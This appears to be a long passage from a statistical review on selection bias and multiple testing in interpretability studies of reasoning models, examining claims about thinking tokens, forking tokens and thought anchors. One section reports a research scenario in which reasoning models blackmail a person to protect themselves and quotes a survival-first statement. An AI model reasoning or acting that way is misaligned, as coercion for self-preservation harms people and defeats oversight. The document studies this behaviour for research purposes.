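**The follow-up shares noise with the score.** Suppose a researcher compares the original word at each position with one alternative, keeps the 5 percent of positions with the largest differences, and then compares the original word with a second alternative at those positions. She samples new continuations for the second alternative but reuses the old ones for the original word. If the three sets of continuations are the same size and no word affects the success rate, the reused set contributes half the variance of each difference, so the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. The second comparison then shows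 an average effect of 1.03 standard errors, although the true effect is zero. With 100 continuations per set and a success rate of 60 percent, this is about 7 percentage points.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated an analysis with the same structure. They selected locations in artificial brain data by the difference between conditions A and D, then tested A against B, which had equal true effects. The test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 0.01 level in 9. The selection step included a valid correction for multiple tests, but this evidently did not keep the later comparison free of bias.

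Shared noise can also create an effect in the opposite direction. If she selects the positions where the original word had the highest success rate, and then subtracts that rate from the rate with the replacement, the correlation between the original rate and the difference is −0.71. Replacing the word would seem to lower success by about 10 points even if it did nothing. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn of a similar error in studies that group neurons by their initial activity and then compare how the groups change.

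A researcher can sometimes safely use the same data for selection and testing by choosing a selection score that is independent of the result. If both arms have 100 continuations, the sum of their success rates is uncorrelated with the difference under the null hypothesis, so she could select by the sum and test the difference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues caution that a sum and a difference are not always independent. If one arm has 100 continuations and the other has 50, the correlation is −1/3 because the smaller arm's success rate is noisier. Selecting by the pooled success rate of all 150 continuations would make the correlation zero.

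**The follow-up is independent of the score, given the true values.** Suppose a researcher selects tokens by their entropy, or by their effect in a first batch of continuations, and then measures the effect in a new batch. For each token, the new estimate is centred on the true effect, even if the token was selected by chance. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) state in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* that when the selection is independent of the data used for the test, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, given that the researcher selected it, equals the ordinary probability of rejecting it. If she tests 50 tokens separately, she still has to correct for 50 tests, but not for how she selected the tokens.

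The condition has to include "given the true values" because tokens with high scores may really have larger effects, in which case the score and the new estimate should be correlated across tokens. The new estimates for the selected tokens will usually be lower than the old ones. If half of the variance in the first batch was noise, the top 5 percent will on average lose half of their lead over the other tokens when she measures them again. The lower estimate is the unbiased one, although the drop can look like a failed replication.

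Whether data count as new also depends on the claim. New continuations from the same 40 questions are enough for a claim about the responses to those questions. But if she picked the kind of word that did best on the 40 questions and wants to generalise to all arithmetic questions, she needs new questions, because chance in which questions were drawn affects both batches. In the earlier example with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the choice of questions accounts for two thirds of the error variance when there are four continuations per question, so the errors in two batches from the same questions would have a correlation of 0.67.

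### Confounding remains in new data

Tokens with high scores can also differ from the rest for a reason unrelated to their importance. Suppose half of all tokens come from easy questions, where 10 percent of tokens pass an entropy threshold and 90 percent of responses are right. The other half come from hard questions, where 30 percent of tokens pass and 50 percent of responses are right. Three quarters of the selected tokens then come from hard questions. As a result, 60 percent of selected tokens come from right responses, compared with 72.5 percent of unselected tokens. A researcher might conclude that high-entropy tokens cause wrong answers, although no token in this example affects the answer.

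The association between entropy and wrong answers is real, but it is confounded because the difficulty of the question causes both. The association would show up again in any new sample, whereas the bias from selection disappears on average once the follow-up uses independent data. A successful replication on new responses is therefore evidence against selection bias but not against confounding. To deal with confounding, a researcher could compare tokens within the same question or replace the token and see whether the answer changes.

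Plant breeders use the same formula to predict real improvements. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the expected gain from selecting plants by an index as the product of the selection intensity φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), the correlation between the index and the plants' genetic merit, and the standard deviation of that merit. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* gives the intensity for keeping 5 percent of candidates as 2.06. The breeder's gain can appear in the next generation because genetic merit is heritable, but an average of 2.06r that comes from shared noise will not appear in the next batch of continuations.

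### How often intervals for a selected winner are right

*Inference conditional on selection* measures how much selection damages confidence intervals in three simulated analyses. In the first, 100 candidates each have one estimate with a standard error of 1, and the analyst computes an ordinary 90 percent interval for the candidate with the largest estimate. The first candidate's true mean is 0, 3.5 or 7, depending on the strength of the signal, and all the others are 0. In the second, an algorithm splits 200 observations into two groups using one of 20 variables, and the interval is for the average outcome in the group with the higher average. In the third, a clustering algorithm divides 200 observations into two groups, and the interval is for the difference between the groups in one of the variables used to form them. Each percentage comes from 2,000 simulated datasets.

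| Analysis | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 estimates | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Half with the higher average | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

The simulation's first figure, 0.85 percent, can be checked by hand. With no signal, the winner's interval contains the true value of 0 only if all 100 estimates are below 1.645, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. Chance can explain the difference between the two figures. The clustering result matters for interpretability because researchers often group tokens or features by their activations and then describe how the groups differ. When there were no real groups, an ordinary interval for such a difference was wrong in 63 percent of the datasets.

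Strong signals are nearly unharmed because selection is then hardly random. A candidate with a true mean of 7 wins almost every time, whatever its error, so the repetitions in which it wins are practically all repetitions. The same holds for selection by a threshold. Suppose a token has a true effect of μ standard errors and the researcher keeps it if the estimate exceeds 1.645. The average overestimate among the repetitions in which she keeps it is φ(1.645 − μ)/(1 − Φ(1.645 − μ)), which gives these values:

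| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of passing | Average overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.03 |

In the experiment on "Wait", one standard error was 6.6 points. If the true effect were also 6.6 points and she reported only estimates that passed this threshold, the reported estimates would average about 15 points, close to the 14 she found.

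Researchers can't see the true effects, but the estimates give some indication of their size. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that shrinks as the winner's lead grows, so the corrected interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead. When a threshold selects 50 tokens, the few with very large effects may need almost no correction, while those just above the threshold need a lot.

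### Conditional and unconditional coverage

A 90 percent interval for a selected token can have unconditional or conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage means that in at least 90 percent of all repetitions, the interval contains the true effect of whichever token was selected that time. Conditional coverage means that this rate holds for each token separately. For example, among the repetitions that select "Wait", at least 90 percent of the intervals contain the true effect of "Wait". Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for individual tokens. The converse is false, because a high rate for one token can offset a low rate for another.

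*Inference conditional on selection* demonstrates this with Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough to cover all candidates at once with the stated probability. For 100 candidates, a 90 percent Bonferroni interval extends 3.29 standard errors to each side instead of 1.645. In the simulation, one candidate had a true mean of 4 and the rest had 0.

| Datasets | Bonferroni coverage | Ordinary coverage |
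|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The true winner was selected | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate was selected | 81.1% | 0% |

These rates imply that the true winner was selected about 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, a candidate with no effect won because its estimate was large, often too far from 0 for even the wide Bonferroni interval to include 0. The Bonferroni intervals look conservative overall, but they miss too often when the wrong candidate is selected.

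The review considers this a strong reason to prefer conditional coverage. Suppose a government trials several programmes and adopts the one with the best result. If that programme is actually inferior, the interval for its effect is also likely to be overconfident. With conditional coverage, the interval is reliable whichever programme the government adopts. Conditional coverage also leads directly to a p-value for the selected target, whereas unconditional coverage averages over different targets and provides no obvious way to test the selected one.

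Fithian and colleagues summarise the conditional view as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates above 1 or below −1. A quantity with no effect still has a 5 percent chance of being tested and falsely rejected, because most of the time no one tests it. But among the quantities with no effect that do get tested, the false rejection rate is 16 percent (0.05/0.317), and this is the rate that matters to someone reading about one of these tests.

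The main drawback of conditional coverage is that the intervals can be very wide. When a token only just beats the runner-up, it could easily have won by luck, so a very wide range of true effects is compatible with the result. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the standard conditional intervals have infinite expected length, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise warns of potentially infinite intervals when the best candidates are close. The review accepts that unconditional coverage may be the more realistic goal when conditioning leaves almost no power. Intervals that cover all candidates at once also have the advantage of remaining valid however the researcher chose among those candidates, even if she looked through the results informally and couldn't write down a selection rule.

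Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue that conditioning also wastes information. They treat selection and testing as a single procedure and show that for every conditional procedure there is an unconditional one that rejects at least as many hypotheses at the same error rate. They call the proof trivial, because the unconditional procedure can simply copy the conditional one. But it can often do better, because it can use the evidence that led to the selection and reject hypotheses that the first step would have discarded. This is a good argument if the aim is to make as many discoveries as possible. It doesn't address the review's objection, because the average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate among wrong choices is high.

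Unconditional methods can be inefficient too. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a Bonferroni interval is still centred on the inflated estimate, so it must be wide enough to absorb the bias. They simulated picking a winner from 100 candidates with no true differences, with some random noise added to the choice. Even the narrowest valid interval centred on the winner's estimate was wider on average than a conditional interval for the same winner, and an analyst would need to know the true means to compute it.

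Andrews and colleagues chose between conditional and unconditional coverage according to the claim being made. In the experiment on charitable giving, they considered conditional coverage the natural requirement because a reader would want to know about the particular incentive that won. For a policy of helping families move to the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimated economic mobility, they preferred unconditional coverage because they wanted to evaluate the policy as a whole, and exactly which neighbourhoods it picked mattered less. By the same reasoning, a paper that singles out "Wait" should aim for conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage is enough for a claim about the average effect of all tokens above a threshold, whichever they turn out to be.

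## Three published claims examined: thinking tokens, forking tokens and thought anchors

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Three papers from 2025 claim that a small part of this text has most of the influence on the answer. Selection bias threatens these claims to different degrees, because the researchers selected parts of the text in different ways and then measured quantities that were more or less closely related to the score used for selection.

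| Claim | Score | Selection rule | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Estimated mutual information with the correct answer | Outliers within a response | Which words are there, and accuracy without those words |
| Forking tokens | Entropy | Top 20 percent of tokens | Accuracy after changes to temperature or training |
| Thought anchors | Change in the final answers when the model rewrites a sentence | None based on the score | Average score for each type of sentence |

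### Thinking tokens and mutual information

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied six reasoning models on 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each token, the researchers scored how much information the model's internal state shared with the correct answer. The score was low and stable for most of a response but jumped at a few tokens, often "So", "Hmm" or "Wait", which the paper calls thinking tokens.

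Mutual information, here the reduction in uncertainty about the answer, describes a whole population of questions. For a single question the correct answer is fixed, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero. Qian and colleagues estimated it with a measure of dependence that is easier to compute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Given n pairs of x and y, the calculation has three steps:

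1. Compute the similarity of every x to every other x. It is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 with distance. This gives an n × n table.
2. Make the same kind of table for the y values.
3. Adjust both tables so that each row and column adds up to zero, multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

The result is large when pairs with similar x also have similar y.

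Here x is the model's activations in its last layer at one token, and y is its activations when it reads the correct answer. One token of one response supplies only one such pair, and for n = 1 the formula gives 0/0. Appendix B contains the formula but doesn't specify what the n pairs are for a single response. If each pair came from one of the 100 problems, each position would have one value for all the problems together, but the paper plots a separate curve for each response. If the pairs were the matching coordinates of the two activation vectors, each response would have its own curve, but the curve would show whether the two vectors have related patterns, which isn't the same as information about the answer.

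The published values are also puzzlingly large. No similarity in the tables can exceed 1, so the HSIC in the appendix can't either. Yet the average scores for the Qwen-based models range from 1.3 to 4.0, so the researchers must have rescaled the measure or used a different version of it.

### What the outlier rule selects from noise

A token counts as a peak if its score is above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the scores in the response. This is the usual box-plot rule for outliers, and it selects some tokens from almost any set of scores, including pure noise.

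For normally distributed noise, Q1 and Q3 are 0.674 standard deviations below and above the mean. The threshold is 0.674 + 1.5 × 1.349 = 2.698 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.35 percent of values exceed it. For exponential noise with a mean of 1, the share of values above t is e⁻ᵗ. The quartiles are ln(4/3) = 0.288 and ln 4 = 1.386, the threshold is 1.386 + 1.5 × 1.099 = 3.034, and 4.8 percent of values exceed it.

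The six models had peaks at between 0.51 and 4.80 percent of their tokens, all within the range that these two kinds of noise produce. The model with the most peaks, a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, averaged 24.5 in 511 tokens, compared with the 24.6 that exponential noise would give.

Qian and colleagues also point out that the peaks are unevenly spaced, and suggest that they may occur at key moments in the reasoning. But random placement produces uneven gaps too. If 24 or 25 peaks fell at random among 511 tokens, the longest gap between neighbours would average about 75 tokens, compared with the 69 reported in the paper. For the model based on Llama 70B, random placement would give an average of about 98, compared with the reported 93.

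The height of the peaks is a little more informative. The paper gives their average distance from the median, in units of Q3 − Q1. For values that pass the rule, this average would be 2.2 with normal noise and 3.0 with exponential noise. Six of the ten published values are between these two. The highest is 4.5, for the Llama 8B reasoning model, so its scores have a longer tail than exponential noise. All five reasoning models also had higher peaks than the models they were trained from, although one pair was close, at 2.60 and 2.55. The same selection rule applies to both models in each pair, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference.

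None of this shows that the peaks are noise. The count could be 24 per response whether or not those tokens carry special information about the answer, so the evidence has to come from which words are at the peaks and what those words do.

### The words at the peaks

The paper lists the 30 most frequent words at each model's peaks, but doesn't compare them with the words in the full responses. A common word will be high on such a list even if peaks occur at random. Some of the words the paper names, such as "The", "the", "we" and "and", are common in any English text. For the Llama 8B model, 100 responses contain about 2,450 peaks. If "So" made up 2 percent of all tokens, about 49 of these peaks would fall on it by chance. A more useful measure is a word's share of the peaks divided by its share of all tokens.

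Another explanation is that the peaks may mark the start of a sentence rather than reflection. Qian and colleagues removed words with little meaning from their list and kept 15 for a later experiment: So, Let, Hmm, I, Okay, First, Wait, But, Now, Then, Since, Therefore, If, Maybe and To. All of them are capitalized, which usually means that they open a sentence, except for "I". The word and the score also come from the same activations, because the researchers took the word that the model's last layer makes most probable. If the activations before a new sentence have an unusual size or direction, they could have a high HSIC with many texts, including the answer to a different problem. Recomputing the scores with answers from other problems would show whether the same words still peak.

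Qian and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to care about peaks, but it relies on a different quantity from the per-token scores. They prove bounds on the model's error rate that improve as the total information in all the activations increases. Each token contributes to this total only what it adds to the tokens before it, so a token with a high score may contribute nothing if earlier tokens already contain the same information.

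### Suppressing the words

The paper's best evidence is an experiment in which the researchers set the probability of thinking tokens to zero, so that the model could not write them. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) fell considerably, but it barely changed when they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen other tokens.

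The researchers chose the words using one set of questions and tested them on new responses to other questions, so chance errors in the HSIC scores can't have caused the drop. Even if every peak in those scores were noise, the experiment would still provide valid evidence about the words on the list.

The comparison is weak because the paper reports suppressing the same number of tokens in each case but doesn't mention matching them by frequency. The vocabulary of such a model has more than 100,000 entries, most of which never appear in a given solution. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, suppressing ten of them would usually change nothing, while suppressing "So", "Let" and "To" would interfere with nearly every paragraph. A fairer comparison would suppress equally frequent words that also open sentences, such as "The" or "We".

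The decline was also uneven, and suppressing more words sometimes raised accuracy temporarily. Qian and colleagues observed that a model that can't write "Wait" may write "But wait" instead. They regard the fluctuations as further support for the importance of thinking tokens. But if both a fall and a rise in accuracy count as support, the experiment can't count against the claim. The fluctuations could also be due to chance, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions and each model gave one answer per question at temperature zero.

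A second study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), points in the other direction. It examined 6,023 responses from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wrong responses contained twice as many thinking tokens as right ones. As in the earlier example of confounding, question difficulty may explain both the extra tokens and the errors. Ding and colleagues therefore penalised eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "however" and "but". Accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, and responses became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter.

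The two results may be compatible. Ding and colleagues penalised mostly words of hesitation, five of which are also on Qian and colleagues' list. The other ten words on that list include "So", "Let", "Then", "Therefore" and "If", which are hard to avoid in a mathematical argument. Losing these words may have caused most of the damage in the first experiment. The two experiments also used different models, and a small model that often repeats itself may benefit more from being cut short.

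The evidence still shows that suppressing this list of words lowers accuracy in the models Qian and colleagues tested. It is still unknown whether these words matter more than equally common ones, or whether the HSIC score helped to find them.

Ding and colleagues' own analysis also contains a selection effect. They argue that the model is overconfident about "wait" because, in the 100 responses where the word occurs most, the model gave it an average probability of 0.88 at the places where it appears. A model writes a word mostly where the word is probable, so this average is high for any word. Suppose the probability of "wait" is 0.9 at one position in 100 and 0.001 at the other 99. The average is about 0.01 over all positions, but about 0.81 over the positions where the word appears.

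### Forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, scored tokens by entropy. They collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's responses to questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. They set a threshold at the 80th percentile, 0.672, and called the tokens above it forking tokens, because the reasoning seemed able to take different directions there. The paper uses natural logarithms, so 0.672 equals 0.97 bits, about the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent.

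Each entropy is exact, so the scores have no winner's curse. A fifth of any set of scores lies above its 80th percentile, so the cut itself is not a discovery. But the finding that half of the tokens are almost completely predictable is informative, because the selection rule doesn't imply it.

The name "fork" came from a separate analysis. The researchers looked at the 100 words with the highest average entropy among those that occurred more than 100 times. These included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Excluding rare words was sensible, because their noisy averages would have put them at the top of the list by chance more often. But most of the roughly 200,000 positions selected by the threshold may contain words that are not on the list. "Wait" is also not always a fork, since the model was usually close to certain when it wrote the word in the responses that Ding and colleagues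 examined.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with tokens in planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases automatically, they grouped sequences of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were in the top 30 percent by entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest may only reflect different ways to phrase the same step.

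Both percentages depend on how common planning tokens are. If 60 percent of planning tokens are in the top 30 percent by entropy, they are twice as common there as in the whole text, however rare they are overall. High-entropy tokens are therefore more likely than average to be planning tokens, but entropy is a poor way to identify them. The 10 percent figure also depends on how planning is defined. The list of phrases is deliberately incomplete, which lowers the figure, and every word in a listed phrase counts as planning, even a predictable one such as "a" in the example.

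### The temperature test

To test whether forking tokens have a special role, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below the threshold. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. Lowering it for forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the others could make the model write nonsense, while raising it for forking tokens gave much better results.

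The responses were new. They answered the same AIME questions that had supplied the threshold, but this is harmless because the researchers set the threshold without looking at accuracy. The difficulty is that entropy determines in advance how a change in temperature will affect a token. Consider a choice between two words. Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root:

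| Probability of the likelier word | At half the temperature | At twice the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9999% | 96.9% |

A lower temperature can't do much to a token that is already certain, so it must have a smaller effect on the low-entropy group. A higher temperature raises the chance of a wrong word at a nearly certain token from 0.1 to 3.1 percent. A response with 5,000 such tokens would then have about 150 wrong words instead of 5. This would produce nonsense in any kind of text, whether or not the other tokens are forks in an argument.

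The test does support the conclusion that anyone who wants more varied responses should add randomness only where the model is already uncertain.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The paper's most influential result concerns reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm makes the tokens in right responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely. Wang and colleagues applied these updates only to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. A model with 32 billion parameters then averaged 70.7 percent accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6 percent after training on all tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 64.4 percent, compared with 61.4 percent. With 8 billion parameters, the difference was only half a point. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens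 gave much worse results.

This experiment avoids the selection bias described in the previous section. The follow-up measurement is the trained model's accuracy on benchmark questions. Chance errors in that accuracy come from the training run and from newly sampled answers. These errors are unrelated to the entropies used to select tokens, so r in the bias formula is about zero.

Selection could still enter through the choice of 20 percent as the share of tokens. Wang and colleagues also tried 10 and 50 percent, and 20 percent did best for the two larger models on the benchmarks they report. The winner's curse may therefore account for part of its lead. The published scores average 16 responses per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

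A valid estimate of the benefit still doesn't prove that the tokens are forks. A simpler explanation for why the other tokens can be left out is that the model was already nearly certain of them. When the model writes a token to which it gave probability p, the update to that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.4 for p = 0.6 but 0.001 for p = 0.999. Nearly certain tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to training, whatever their role in the reasoning. The same arithmetic would explain why training on the low-entropy tokens alone works badly.

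### Comparisons with random tokens

If a random fifth of the tokens worked as well, high entropy would have no special value for training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B. In a preliminary experiment, a random 20 percent of tokens achieved 97.8 percent of the score that the model reached with all tokens. Such a sample contains only about a fifth of the high-entropy tokens. In their main experiment, they repeated each training run to see how much the results vary:

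| Tokens used in training | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| High entropy only | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

The averages are too close to separate the three methods. High-entropy tokens did best on MATH and Minerva but worst on AIME, the hardest test, where random tokens scored 6.3 points higher. That gap is several times the variation between runs, which was about ±1 point.

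Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, found the opposite on AIME questions, where high-entropy tokens clearly beat both random tokens and all tokens. But on questions about images, the advantage over random tokens nearly disappeared. The average score over seven visual benchmarks was 56.5 percent with the top 20 percent of tokens and 57.1 percent with all of them. Jin and colleagues attribute this to tokens that depend on the image but have low entropy because the image makes the model's predictions certain. They criticize entropy selection because the top 20 percent contains only 59 percent of the tokens that react most to noise in the image. A random fifth would contain 20 percent of them, so entropy is still about three times better than chance at finding these tokens.

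Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, repeated the comparison between high-entropy tokens and all tokens on smaller Qwen2.5 models. Average accuracy changed from 12.2 to 11.6 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 18.5 to 17.9 percent for the 3-billion model, and from 29.1 to 29.9 percent for the 7-billion model. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that larger models benefit more, but each number comes from a single random seed, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

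Position is another property that a comparison should hold constant. Li and colleagues found that training only on tokens from the beginning of responses mostly failed, and that training only on tokens from the end was worse than training on all tokens. They ran these tests as controls for a different score, which measures how widely a token's attention is spread, but the results imply that a token's position affects training. If high-entropy tokens are more common in some parts of a response, a random comparison set should be drawn from the same parts.

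Together, these experiments support the claim that a model can learn from a fifth of its tokens with little or no loss. Some evidence suggests that high-entropy tokens are the best fifth for large models on mathematical text, but the comparisons with random tokens gave conflicting results. None of the training experiments tests whether the selected tokens determine the direction of an argument. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, which removed tokens one at a time, found almost no correlation between a token's entropy and the effect of removing it.

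### Thought anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, directly measured whether individual sentences in a response change the final answer. For each sentence, they had a reasoning model continue 100 times from the point just before it, writing a new sentence in its place, and 100 times from the point just after it. They scored the sentence by comparing the two sets of final answers with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

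The model often writes the same sentence again in slightly different words, and such a continuation reveals little about what would happen without the sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations in which the new sentence differed sufficiently in meaning from the original. This filter is itself a selection, but it does not bias the causal comparison. A language model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so the kept continuations show what follows from the alternative sentences.

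The main analysis covered 20 responses to 10 problems, with the responses averaging 144 sentences each. Another language model sorted the sentences by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating. On average, planning sentences and sentences that express doubt or go back on an earlier step had higher scores than sentences that recall facts or calculate. The paper calls sentences with an unusually large influence thought anchors.

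This design mostly avoids the winner's curse because a sentence's category depends on its wording, and every sentence in a category counts towards the average, whatever its score. The noise from re-feeding a text to the model should also have little effect on these averages.

The averages can still be wrong for a reason unrelated to selection. KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between two sets of answers push it above zero even when there is no true effect. Its expected value is then approximately (k − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where k is the number of possible answers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations. With five answers and 100 continuations on each side, this is 0.04. If the filter leaves only 25 on one side, it rises to 0.10. The error can therefore differ between categories. Calculations may often reappear in the same form, which leaves fewer continuations,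 and planning sentences may come when more answers are still possible. Either would raise a category's scores. Comparing two sets of continuations from the same point would show how large this error is for each category.

The ranking of categories also depends on how importance is defined. When Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation can change the answer the model would give at that point even if an earlier plan made the calculation inevitable. The two methods measure different things, so neither result refutes the other.

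### Where selection can still enter

Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each, they used one right and one wrong response. Selecting problems this way doesn't bias the scores, because the new continuations are independent of the test runs, but it limits the claim to problems of medium difficulty. It also guarantees that something in each response will matter. If the model solves a problem half the time, its chance of success has to move from 50 percent to either 0 or 100 by the end of any response. It remains open whether a few sentences account for most of that movement or many sentences contribute a little.

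Claims about individual sentences are more exposed to selection than claims about categories. In the paper's case study, the model has to work out how many binary digits a number needs. Its chance of success declines from the sixth to the twelfth sentence, then rises sharply at the thirteenth, where it turns to converting the number to decimal. The researchers chose this sentence because of its effect in a set of continuations, and they used the same continuations to describe that effect.

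With 100 continuations on each side and a success rate near one half, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of 7 points. Among 144 sentences without any effect, the largest change in either direction would average about 20 points. The continuations that start after the twelfth sentence are also the ones that start before the thirteenth, so if their success rate is low by chance, the twelfth sentence looks harmful and the thirteenth looks helpful. The content of the thirteenth sentence makes a real effect plausible, and 200 new continuations would give an unbiased estimate of its size.

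The paper also looks for attention heads (components that control which earlier text the model uses) that concentrate on a few sentences. The researchers selected the 16 heads with the highest concentration scores. To check whether the ranking holds on other data, they compared scores from two halves of the problems. The correlation was 0.67, so concentration is a fairly stable property of a head. The selected heads tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. This agreement would look far more remarkable without the comparison to randomly chosen heads, which have an average correlation of 0.45.

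Sentences that receive more attention from these heads also tend to influence later sentences more in the resampling experiment, with an average correlation of 0.22. Sentence position might explain the correlation, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that position confounds the attention results. Shared chance errors don't explain it, because the two measurements have separate sources of noise.

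### Content that comes back

A model may drop an idea at one point and express it a few sentences later. The resampling score would then be low even if the idea is essential. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem by resampling each time similar content returns and counting how many attempts it takes to keep it out. This count is called the sentence's resilience. The paper also introduces an importance score that uses only continuations in which the content never reappears.

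They applied both scores to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail someone whose affair it has discovered, apparently to protect itself. For each of four reasoning models, they studied 20 responses that led to blackmail. With the original score, all types of sentence looked about equally important, so planning sentences did not stand out as they had in mathematics. They stood out again with the new score.

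The new score has a weakness that the original lacks, because it selects continuations by what happens after the sentence, which may have the same causes as the outcome. Suppose that 80 percent of continuations end in blackmail whether or not a certain planning sentence is present, and that after its removal the model restates the plan in exactly the continuations that end in blackmail. The original score correctly shows that removing the sentence makes no difference. The new score compares the 80 percent rate with the rate among continuations in which the plan never returned, which is zero. This large difference might mean that blackmail requires a plan somewhere in the text, or only that continuations that would end in blackmail anyway tend to mention one.

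Macar and colleagues also inserted new sentences into responses, for example to express doubt. They first used the five positions with the highest original scores in each response, which could have made the effects unrepresentative. They then repeated the experiment at random positions and got similar results. Their conclusion that sentences sampled from the model itself change its decisions more than handwritten ones do therefore doesn't depend on choosing high-scoring positions. The similar results also suggest that the model was not unusually easy to influence at those positions.

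Their finding about self-preservation is less vulnerable to the weakness of the new score. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest type to remove, and their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. For a rate near 50 percent, this corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. If continuations that end in blackmail are also more likely to mention survival, selecting those that never mention it should exaggerate the effect, yet there was almost no effect. However, the experiment would not detect a motive that affects the decision without appearing in the text.

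## Correcting for many tests

A search for important features usually covers far more candidates than the 144 sentences of a long response. Suppose a researcher has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and tests each one for a difference in activity between right and wrong responses. If no feature is related to correctness, each test has a 5 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. She should expect about 819 significant features (16,384 × 0.05), and anyone who reads through them will find some that seem related to errors.

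Most of her significant findings can be false even when some of the effects are real. If 200 of the features are related to correctness and the test detects 80 percent of them, she gets 160 true findings and about 809 false ones, so 83 percent of her significant findings are false.

### Two error rates

Corrections apply to a family of tests, the tests whose errors the researcher wants to limit together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. Without a correction, this rate is nearly 100 percent for 16,384 independent tests of true null hypotheses.

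The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all findings:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones. The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when there are no findings. If no real effects exist, every finding is false, so the share is 1 whenever there is a finding, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. The two differ when there are many real effects. A list of 100 features with five false ones is consistent with an FDR of 5 percent, but a method that regularly produces such lists has a family-wise error rate near 100 percent.

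*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the FDR because it is less conservative and so suits exploratory work, where a few mistakes in a list of features for further study are acceptable. The family-wise error rate is more appropriate when a single false finding would be serious, for example if an auditor is about to report that a particular feature makes a model hide its errors.

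### Three corrections on one list

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate to α by comparing each of m p-values with α/m. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, here m × α/m = α. With 16,384 features and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.000003, so an estimate has to be 4.7 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant.

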